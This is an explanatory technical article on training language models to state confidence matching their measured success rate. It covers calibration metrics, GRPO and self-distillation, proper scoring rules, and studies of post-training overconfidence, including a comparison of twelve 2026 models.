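# Training language models to state confidence that matches their own measured success rate

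## What calibrated confidence is and how it is trained

A language model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. Most current models will state such a number with an answer if the prompt asks for one. People can use it to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or discard it, but after the usual training it tends to be too high. One family of methods addresses this by sampling several answers to the same question, measuring the fraction that are correct, and training the model to state that fraction as its confidence.

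A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model for a given prompt. A verifier is a program or a judge that marks a rollout right (1) or wrong (0). Stated confidence, often called "verbalized confidence" in the literature, is the model's written estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that its answer is right. The success rate is the probability that a rollout from the current model answers a given prompt correctly.

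### Scoring a set of confidence numbers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 0.9 confidence in each answer, and gets five right. Researchers commonly use four scores to evaluate such a record.

The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A positive gap means the model is overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, Salesforce AI Research, 2026) reports the gap because the usual calibration scores don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

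Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Ten bins of equal width are a common choice. All ten answers in the example fall into one bin, so ECE equals the overall gap between accuracy and average confidence, |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.4. If a model is overconfident on easy-looking questions and underconfident on others, these errors can cancel so that the overall gap is zero while ECE stays large.

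The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model states 0.9 confidence on every answer and gets half of them right, each right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a mean of 0.41.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. All 25 tie, so AUROC is 12.5/25 = 0.5, exactly what random numbers would achieve on average. (Zhang and colleagues also use a stricter ranking score that gives ties nothing.)

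These scores measure two different properties. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers with that confidence are right; formally, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value p that the model uses. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, treat the two as orthogonal tasks, and small changes to the ten-question example show why. Accuracy is five out of ten in every row:

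| Confidence on the five right / five wrong answers | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The model that writes 0.5 on every answer has a perfect ECE because its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but its scores are useless for picking out mistakes. The model that writes 0.95 and 0.85 ranks its answers perfectly, but every answer it scores at 0.85 is wrong. The most useful of the four models, in the last row, has a worse ECE than the one that always writes 0.5.

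Constant confidence of this kind occurs in real training runs. In *CALIBER*, a paper from Cohere Labs, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with several calibration methods and tested them on mathematics problems with numerical answers. One method, which asks for the confidence before the model starts to reason, reached an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. The model's accuracy was 0.828, so stating 0.828 confidence on every question would give a Brier score of 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142. The measured Brier score was 0.143, so the model had in effect learned to state its average accuracy. The paper's proposed method had practically the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797 and a Brier score of 0.115, so ECE alone would not have distinguished the two methods.

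### Three sources of a confidence number

A confidence number can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a number the model writes.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a confidence score with almost no extra computation and no further sampling. However, most commercial interfaces do not expose these probabilities, and long answers need some correction for length. A deeper problem is that the probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, not whether the claim is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

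The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five open models and four question-answering datasets. The mean token score of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The mean score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the longer prompt. The score also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably after the longer prompt, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757.

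Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, add a further distortion. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the average probability of the answer tokens in a model trained to reason about HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. ECE was 0.36. The model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning and then only copies it out, so the answer tokens have probabilities near 1. AUROC was still 0.72, the highest of the methods in that comparison, which means the probabilities ranked the model's answers well even though they did not match its accuracy.

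A variant called P(True) shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. In a typical set-up, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) makes "True" option A and takes the probability of the token "A" as the confidence. The prompt asks about correctness directly, but the method needs the same access to token probabilities.

Self-consistency measures confidence by agreement among repeated samples, and it needs only the model's text output. One samples K answers to the same question and uses the share that match the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. This requires generating K full responses for every question a user asks, each with a complete chain of thought if the model is a reasoning model. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer all K times and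 receive a confidence of 1.0.

The third source is stated confidence. It takes a few extra tokens and works through any text interface, often with one added line in the prompt; Zhang and colleagues ask for a "confidence level (0.0-1.0)" after the answer. Without training, the numbers are poor. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that most were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people express confidence, while accuracy at each level was much lower. When Kim and Kang gave the model ready-made answers and had it write only the probability, the number barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. On the models' own answers, across different questions, stated confidence reached a mean AUROC of 0.702. These two results may mean that the number depends more on how hard the question looks than on whether the particular answer is right.

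The best source of confidence depends on the models and on how it is measured. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement worked better than stated confidence on the models of 2023, while other studies disagree on whether stated confidence is better than token-based scores. In 8 of their 20 combinations, Kim and Kang could reverse which of those two did better just by changing where they read the token score. For reasoning models, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement on 17 tasks. In mathematics, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 71.3 (on a scale of 100) from a single sample and 81.4 when averaged over eight. Agreement had 70.6 with two samples and 79.4 with eight. An equal mixture of the two signals reached 84.2 with only two samples, more than either gave alone with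 eight, and it also beat them in this way in the other sciences and the humanities. The two signals therefore carry partly different information, and a model that could express in one pass what is learned from repeated sampling would save a good deal of computing.

Training a model to write better confidence numbers can also improve the other sources of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method for stated confidence. It also calculates confidence from the model's full probability distribution over the digits 0 to 9, instead of using only the digit the model wrote. On tasks like those in training, the method raised the AUROC of this calculated confidence from 83.60 to 87.66.

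### A self-report and a measurement

A model generates a stated confidence of 0.9 the same way it generates the rest of its answer, by computing probabilities for the next token and sampling from them. This process uses no record of how often the model has been right on such prompts. The number reflects what tended to follow similar text in training, so it will be high if the training text was full of confident people and confident demonstrations. The number can still carry information, as the AUROC figures above show, but nothing in the process makes it match the model's success rate.

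Marked rollouts provide the missing tie. Write $R(x,a)$ for the verifier's mark on answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the model's distribution over responses to that prompt. The success rate and its estimate from K rollouts are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,a)], \qquad \hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x,a_k).$$

If the verifier marks five of eight rollouts right, the empirical success rate $\hat\mu(x)$ is 0.625. This measurement does not depend on what the model writes about itself. Its sampling error shrinks as the number of rollouts K grows, and someone else can repeat it and get about the same result.

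Success rate and agreement among samples are both calculated from repeated answers to the same question. Success rate measures how often the answers are correct, while agreement measures how often they match each other, so eight identical wrong answers have an agreement of 1 and a success rate of 0. Measuring success rate requires a verifier, which usually needs a reference answer. A user's new question does not come with one, so the success rate should be measured during training, where reference answers exist, and the model has to learn to predict it.

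### Post-training in outline

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful. The methods for training confidence build on three forms of post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with finished responses, raising the probability of each token in those responses. If a response ends with "Confidence: 1.0", the model learns to write that confidence statement whether or not it could have solved the problem itself.

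Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has been the standard way to train reasoning models. The model writes its own responses and gets a reward of 1 for each one the verifier marks right and 0 for any other. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether or not the model expressed doubt. In *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, MIT EECS's account of the work for a general audience, Mehul Damani says the approach "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

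Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network to predict how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. With a group of G rollouts and rewards $R^1,\dots,R^G$, rollout $i$ has the advantage

$$\hat A^i = \frac{R^i - \mathrm{mean}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}{\mathrm{std}(R^1,\dots,R^G)},$$

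in the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives for 0/1 rewards. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so, within limits that keep each step small. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. Since the advantage is "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers", as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods.

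In this basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of any confidence number, so a correct answer reinforces whatever number was stated with it. The group mean of the 0/1 rewards, 0.25 in the example, is the empirical success rate. Ordinary GRPO computes this mean for every prompt but uses it only as a baseline. A calibration method can reuse it without extra sampling.

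On-policy distillation trains a model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher) on text that the student has written. In the version that Zhang and colleagues study, both are one model with different inputs. The student sees only the prompt $x$, as it will after deployment. The teacher also sees a privileged context $z$, such as a worked solution or feedback from the verifier. The student writes a response $y$; then, at each position, both compute a distribution over the next token, and training reduces the sum of the differences:

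$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,z)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response up to position $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far distribution $p$ is from $q$. The loss is called "reverse KL" because the student's distribution comes first. The loss is large when the student puts substantial probability where the teacher puts almost none. As a simplified example, suppose "0.6" and "1.0" are the only possible numbers at the confidence position. The teacher, which is given the solution, assigns "1.0" a probability of 0.99, and the student assigns each number 0.5. The divergence is about 1.61. If the student's probability for "1.0" rises to 0.9, the divergence falls to about 0.14.

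Distillation gives a training signal at every token, while RLVR gives one reward for the whole response, so distillation is an efficient way to pass on reasoning. But the same loss also applies to the tokens that state confidence, where it moves the student towards the certainty of a teacher that has seen the solution.

### Why squared error favours the true probability

To train a model towards honest numbers, one needs a formula under which honesty is the best policy. A scoring rule $S(q,c)$ assigns a penalty to a confidence $q$ once the outcome $c$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is known. It is proper if the expected penalty is least when $q$ equals the true probability $p$ that the answer is right, and strictly proper if no other value does as well. Squared error, the rule behind the Brier score, is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines:

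$$\mathbb{E}[(q-c)^2] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$

$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only at $q=p$. For example, the ten-question model has an accuracy of 0.5, so writing 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.4² + 0.25 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for writing 0.5.

Squaring the error matters because training on absolute error would directly teach overconfidence. Under absolute error, the expected penalty is $p + q(1-2p)$, which is linear in $q$, so the best value is always 0 or 1. A model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for writing 0.6 but only 0.40 for writing 1.0.

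The logarithmic score, $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. Its penalty has no upper limit, which Damani and colleagues show causes problems when the score is part of a reward. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, although Zhang and colleagues class it as one in an appendix. It is not an average of penalties on single answers, and a model can bring it to zero by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

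Squared error also works when the target is the empirical success rate $\hat\mu(x)$ over $K$ rollouts instead of a single outcome. If the rollouts are independent and the confidence $q$ depends only on the prompt, the expected value of $(q-\hat\mu(x))^2$ is $(q-\mu(x))^2 + \mu(x)(1-\mu(x))/K$. The minimum is still at the true success rate $\mu(x)$, and the variance of the target is $K$ times smaller.

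### The procedure as a whole

To measure a model's success rate on a training prompt, developers sample K rollouts from the current model under the conditions it will meet in use, without the worked solution, and average the verifier's marks (Zhang and colleagues use K = 8). They then train the model to state that rate, either by distillation, where the rate replaces the confidence in the training text, or by reinforcement learning, where the reward falls as the stated confidence moves away from the rate. They sample again during training because the old success rates become out of date as the model improves. Finally, they test the model on questions not used in training and measure accuracy and AUROC as well as ECE and the Brier score, since a model can lower its calibration error by stating its average success rate for every question.

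## Diagnosing overconfidence after ordinary post-training

Pre-trained language models tend to be fairly well calibrated, and much of their overconfidence appears during post-training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, compared the MMLU results of models from four families before and after post-training. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and they used the probability of the chosen answer letter as the model's confidence. This confidence was close to accuracy before post-training but consistently too high after supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. The post-trained Gemma-3-12B-Instruct had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 23.68% on MMLU, and GPT-4o had 21.23% on a set of medical questions.

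Those figures come from token probabilities. Stated confidence is also too high after RLVR and after on-policy distillation, though the two methods affect it differently.

### Rewards that ignore confidence

The RLVR reward depends only on whether the verifier marks the answer correct, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, whatever confidence the model states. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining to answer, which gets zero.

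A reward that ignores confidence might be expected to leave it alone, but in practice confidence rises. Finlay and colleagues also trained their 30-billion-parameter model, and a smaller one of 7 billion, with plain RLVR for 500 steps on mathematics problems. Their starting point, "Base", was a checkpoint that had learned only the output format. They tested both versions on held-out problems of the same kind (BigMathDigits), on difficult science questions (GPQA) and on two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA). Each cell shows the value before and after RLVR:

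| Model | Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | BigMathDigits | 0.761 → 0.789 | 0.208 → 0.211 | 0.644 → 0.502 |
| 7B | GPQA | 0.357 → 0.386 | 0.419 → 0.609 | 0.584 → 0.503 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.629 → 0.645 | 0.276 → 0.317 | 0.763 → 0.674 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.051 → 0.049 | 0.720 → 0.789 | 0.592 → 0.627 |
| 30B | BigMathDigits | 0.751 → 0.833 | 0.137 → 0.162 | 0.609 → 0.528 |
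| 30B | GPQA | 0.540 → 0.599 | 0.248 → 0.400 | 0.626 → 0.503 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.526 → 0.574 | 0.298 → 0.418 | 0.597 → 0.509 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.036 → 0.051 | 0.887 → 0.942 | 0.583 → 0.506 |

ECE rose in all eight comparisons and AUROC fell in seven. On mathematics, the 7B model's ECE barely changed, but its AUROC dropped almost to chance, so its confidence was of little use for picking out wrong answers.

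If a model states 1.0 on every answer, its ECE equals its error rate. The 7B model's error rate on mathematics after RLVR was 1 − 0.789 = 0.211, the same as its ECE. The 30B model's error rate on GPQA was 0.401 and its ECE was 0.400. Both models were therefore stating almost complete certainty on nearly every answer in these two tests. The 7B model stated lower confidence on the factual questions in SimpleQA, where its error rate was 0.951 and its ECE was 0.789.

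The same check works on the RLVR results of Damani and colleagues. On HotpotQA, the training task, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, again equal to the error rate. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% to 53.9%), while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, also equal to the error rate. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA because more answers were right, even though the stated confidence became less informative (AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50). Isha Puri, a co-lead author, told MIT EECS, "The models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time." Her description fits the six unfamiliar datasets better than HotpotQA.

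It is less certain why confidence rises when the reward does not depend on it. One likely cause is that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If rollouts with higher confidence are right slightly more often than other rollouts for the same prompt, high numbers receive positive advantages more often than low ones. The update makes high numbers more probable, and this continues until all the rollouts state the same number. The model would lose its useful confidence signal because that signal was correlated with reward.

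This cannot be the whole explanation. Damani and colleagues trained their RLVR model to produce only reasoning and an answer, and asked for a confidence number only at test time, yet the number still went to nearly 1. Perhaps training on reasoning that ends in a firm answer makes the text before the number more assertive.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy distillation acts directly on the confidence tokens. Zhang and colleagues studied two versions that give the teacher different privileged context. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) uses a reference answer from the dataset, while Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) uses one of the model's own rollouts that the verifier has just marked correct. They argue that the student picks up the teacher's certainty without the evidence behind it, and support this with three propositions.

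The propositions compare the student's success rate $\mu(X)$ with $\mu_T(X,Z)$, the teacher's success rate when it also sees the context $Z$.

**Proposition 1 (information gap).** If the context $Z$ carries information about correctness $R$ beyond the prompt $X$, so that $I(R;Z\mid X)>0$, then no function of the prompt alone equals $\mu_T(X,Z)$, and the prompt-only prediction with the smallest squared error is $\mu(X)$.

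For the proof, suppose some function $g(X)$ did equal $\mu_T(X,Z)$. Averaging over contexts gives $g(X)=\Pr(R=1\mid X)$, so the context would make no difference to the chance of success, which contradicts the assumption. The best prediction under squared error is always the conditional mean, and here

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[R\mid X,Z]\mid X\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid X]=\mu(X).$$

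The remaining error is the variance of $\mu_T$ across contexts. If two equally likely contexts give success rates of 0.99 and 0.6, the best prediction is 0.795 and the mean squared error is 0.195² ≈ 0.038.

**Proposition 3 (optimism bias).** Suppose developers choose contexts that help, so that the teacher's average success rate is at least $\mu(X)$ on every prompt and higher on some. Then the teacher's success rate, averaged over prompts and contexts, exceeds the student's.

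The proof only requires averaging over prompts. If a difference is never negative and is positive on a set of prompts with non-zero probability, its mean is positive.

Propositions 1 and 3 cannot describe the same distribution of contexts. In Proposition 1, the teacher's average success rate across contexts equals the student's, while Proposition 3 assumes contexts for which that average is higher. The equation above requires contexts and outcomes to come from one joint distribution that gives the student's own behaviour when averaged over contexts. Training contexts don't meet this condition because developers choose them to raise the success rate.

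Measurements in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) support the assumption in Proposition 3. A 1.7-billion-parameter model continued partial solutions taken from its own failed attempts. It reached a correct answer in 77% of cases with the reference solution in its prompt and 37% without it. An unrelated reference gave 32%, so the gain came from the content of the solution. With contexts like these, the best prediction of the teacher's success rate from the prompt alone is the teacher's average, which is too high for the student.

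Proposition 3 therefore shows that the teacher's success rate is a poor confidence target for the current student. But it adds little to its assumption, and showing that the student is overconfident would take two more steps.

The proposition concerns how often the teacher succeeds, but the student imitates what the teacher writes. Zhang and colleagues' example prompts suggest a direct way for overconfidence to reach the student. The reference answer in the SDFT teacher's prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher can copy that number without assessing anything. Their remedy replaces the number with the student's measured success rate.

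The other is that $\mu(X)$ changes during training. Distillation is meant to raise the student's success rate towards the teacher's, so a confidence of 0.95 that is far too high at the start may be nearly right by the end. The bias in Proposition 3 is a gap at one moment in training, so the proposition does not determine whether the gap grows or shrinks.

The word "information" also causes a technical problem. If a dataset contains one fixed solution per question, the solution is a function of the question, so $I(R;Z\mid X)$ is zero. The student's uncertainty is just as real in this case, because it cannot work out the solution, but Shannon information ignores limits on computation. Strictly speaking, Proposition 1 therefore does not cover this common case.

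### Does the teacher's certainty sharpen the student?

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: $H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is zero when one outcome is certain. **Proposition 2, entropy collapse**, concerns the model's reasoning text $A$. If the context carries information about that text beyond the prompt, then

$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X)<H(A\mid X).$$

The equality is the chain rule for entropy, and the inequality holds because the subtracted term is positive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the teacher is sharper than the student and that matching it makes the student artificially certain.

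But $H(A\mid X)$ in this formula is the entropy of the teacher's answer distribution averaged over contexts. The inequality does not involve the student's actual policy. Suppose the teacher gives the first of two possible answers a probability of 0.4 in one context and 0.6 in another, and the two contexts are equally likely. The teacher's entropy is 0.673 in each context and the mixture's is 0.693, as the proposition requires. A student that gives one answer a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of only 0.056, so imitating the teacher in these contexts would make it less certain.

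A teacher with the solution also varies in confidence. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, the teacher's entropy was 0.461 along the student's failed attempts and 0.297 along the verified ones.

The effect on the student also depends on the direction of the loss. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$, and a student that cannot see the context minimises it by matching the plain average of the teachers' distributions. That average is more spread out than the teachers' distributions are, by the inequality in Proposition 2, so forward KL can increase a student's uncertainty.

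Zhang and colleagues use reverse KL, which has a different optimum. *AVSD* (2026), a method for combining several privileged teachers, describes the reverse-KL update as a separate advantage for every possible token, positive where the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. When different contexts push the same token in different directions, the student settles where the pushes balance. Let $t_z$ be the teacher's next-token distribution under context $z$ and $s$ the student's. Then

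$$\mathbb{E}_z[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,t_z)]=\sum_v s(v)\bigl(\log s(v)-\mathbb{E}_z[\log t_z(v)]\bigr)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,g)-\log C,$$

$$g(v)=\frac{1}{C}\exp\bigl(\mathbb{E}_z[\log t_z(v)]\bigr),\qquad C=\sum_v \exp\bigl(\mathbb{E}_z[\log t_z(v)]\bigr).$$

Since $C$ does not depend on the student, the minimum is at $s=g$, the normalised geometric mean of the teachers.

Suppose a confidence position has two possible tokens, "1.0" and "0.5", and the teacher gives "1.0" a probability of 0.99 in one context and 0.6 in another, equally likely context. The geometric means are √(0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.771 for "1.0" and √(0.01 × 0.4) ≈ 0.063 for "0.5". After normalising, the student's best probability for "1.0" is 0.92, compared with a plain average of 0.795. The student's entropy is then 0.27, which is lower than the average entropy of the teacher's two distributions, 0.36.

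So reverse KL can sharpen a student, though for a different reason from the one in Proposition 2. With two options, it averages the teachers' log-odds, and a teacher whose probability is near 0 or 1 has such extreme log-odds that it dominates the average. This can move the student's probability up or down. For example, teachers at 0.6 and 0.01 give 0.11, below their plain average of 0.305. In practice, confidence rises if many contexts lead the teacher to put nearly all its probability on "1.0" and few do so for a low number, as one would expect from prompts that contain a correct answer and a confidence of 1.0.

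Teachers that contradict each other cancel out. *PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the context is highly informative and the teacher is perfect, yet the student gains neither skill nor certainty. The task is to write a string of $T$ bits, and the verifier accepts only strings whose bits are all the same. The student writes random bits and succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$. The teacher sees one random bit that the student cannot see, repeats it at every position, and always succeeds. Averaged over contexts, the teacher gives each bit a probability of one half. The student already does the same, so forward KL produces no update. Reverse KL has the same optimum if one softens the teacher's predictions slightly, since 0.99 and 0.01 also combine to 0.5.

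All these optima apply to a student that can adjust its probabilities freely at each point in the text. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so the effect of distillation on confidence has to be measured.

### The gap shrinks while confidence rises

Zhang and colleagues measured it with two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on chemistry questions and on a tool-use task in which the model has to choose the right software call. The cells give the overconfidence gap in percentage points:

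| Model and task | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

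Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank every time. ECE also fell in all eight. These results contradict their claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap. The improvement was negligible for Qwen3-8B on tool use, but on science questions SDPO removed more than three quarters of the gap simply by teaching the model to answer correctly.

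Post-training moved confidence towards 1 regardless of accuracy, and confidence ended up at a similar level whether accuracy was 49% or 81%. Saturation like this can stop confidence from ranking right answers above wrong ones. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B gave a right tool call strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%. However, the same score improved in six of the eight comparisons.

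When confidence rises but accuracy barely does, the model becomes more overconfident. Zhang and colleagues also tested each SDFT model on the task it had not been trained on. ECE rose after distillation in all four cases, slightly for Qwen3-8B (0.587 to 0.599 on chemistry) and more for Olmo (0.492 to 0.574). Damani and colleagues saw the same pattern with RLVR on six unfamiliar datasets.

The privileged teacher is probably not the main cause either. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, which has no teacher, and ECE was higher than with SDPO in three of the four settings. On tool use with Qwen3-8B, the two were nearly equal, at 0.304 and 0.298. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward can by itself leave a model about as badly calibrated as distillation does.

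### Twelve commercial and open models in April 2026

Zhang and colleagues also tested twelve leading models of the time on the chemistry questions, without any further training. All twelve now have successors, so the results describe models of early 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 0.838 | 0.0 | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 0.802 | 7.3 | 0.080 |
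| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 0.874 | 15.0 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 0.997 | 27.8 | 0.278 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 0.929 | 21.5 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 0.608 | −2.5 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 0.989 | 36.0 | 0.360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 0.984 | 36.5 | 0.365 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 0.979 | 37.9 | 0.379 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 1.000 | 42.4 | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56.7% | 1.000 | 43.3 | 0.433 |
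| MiniMax M2.5 | 47.6% | 0.974 | 49.8 | 0.498 |

Ten of the twelve models were overconfident on average, eight of them by more than 20 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly calibrated on this test. GPT-5.2 was underconfident by 2.5 points on average, but its ECE was larger, at 0.106 (10.6 points), so it must have been overconfident on some groups of answers and underconfident on others.

Zhang and colleagues derive a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration" from these results. A scaling law is normally a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data or computing budget, but they use the phrase loosely to mean that greater capability does not eliminate overconfidence. Even this looser claim fits the table poorly, because more accurate models had smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a model that always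 states 1.0 has a gap equal to its error rate, but the most accurate model had no gap.

The differences between developers are more informative. Four of the models scored between 71.4% and 72.9%, but their gaps ranged from 7.3 to 27.8 points. Something other than capability must account for this nearly fourfold difference, and the developers' post-training choices are an obvious candidate. All four Gemini models stated an average confidence of at least 0.98, regardless of their accuracy.

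Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of scale more cleanly by using SDFT to train Qwen3 models at six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Mean confidence stayed near 1.0 at every size, so scale alone did not make these models express doubt. The test does not show that distillation causes overconfidence in commercial models, because their developers do not disclose how they trained them.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

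Comparisons across developers mix many causes. In a more controlled study from July 2026, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same pool of mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. On-policy distillation used the larger model as the teacher, rather than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself with a worked solution in its prompt.

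They measured confidence from token probabilities and did not ask for a stated number. At each position they took the $k$ most probable next tokens and computed

$$c=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in \text{top-}k}\log p(v).$$

The value is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the other $k-1$ tokens then have very small probabilities and large negative logarithms.

They used this score at three stages. Before reasoning, they checked whether confidence at the first position predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. During reasoning, they stopped solutions whose confidence fell below a threshold. After reasoning, they kept only the most confident tenth of the solutions and took the majority vote among those. The averages over four mathematics benchmarks were:

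| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote, all solutions | Majority vote, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

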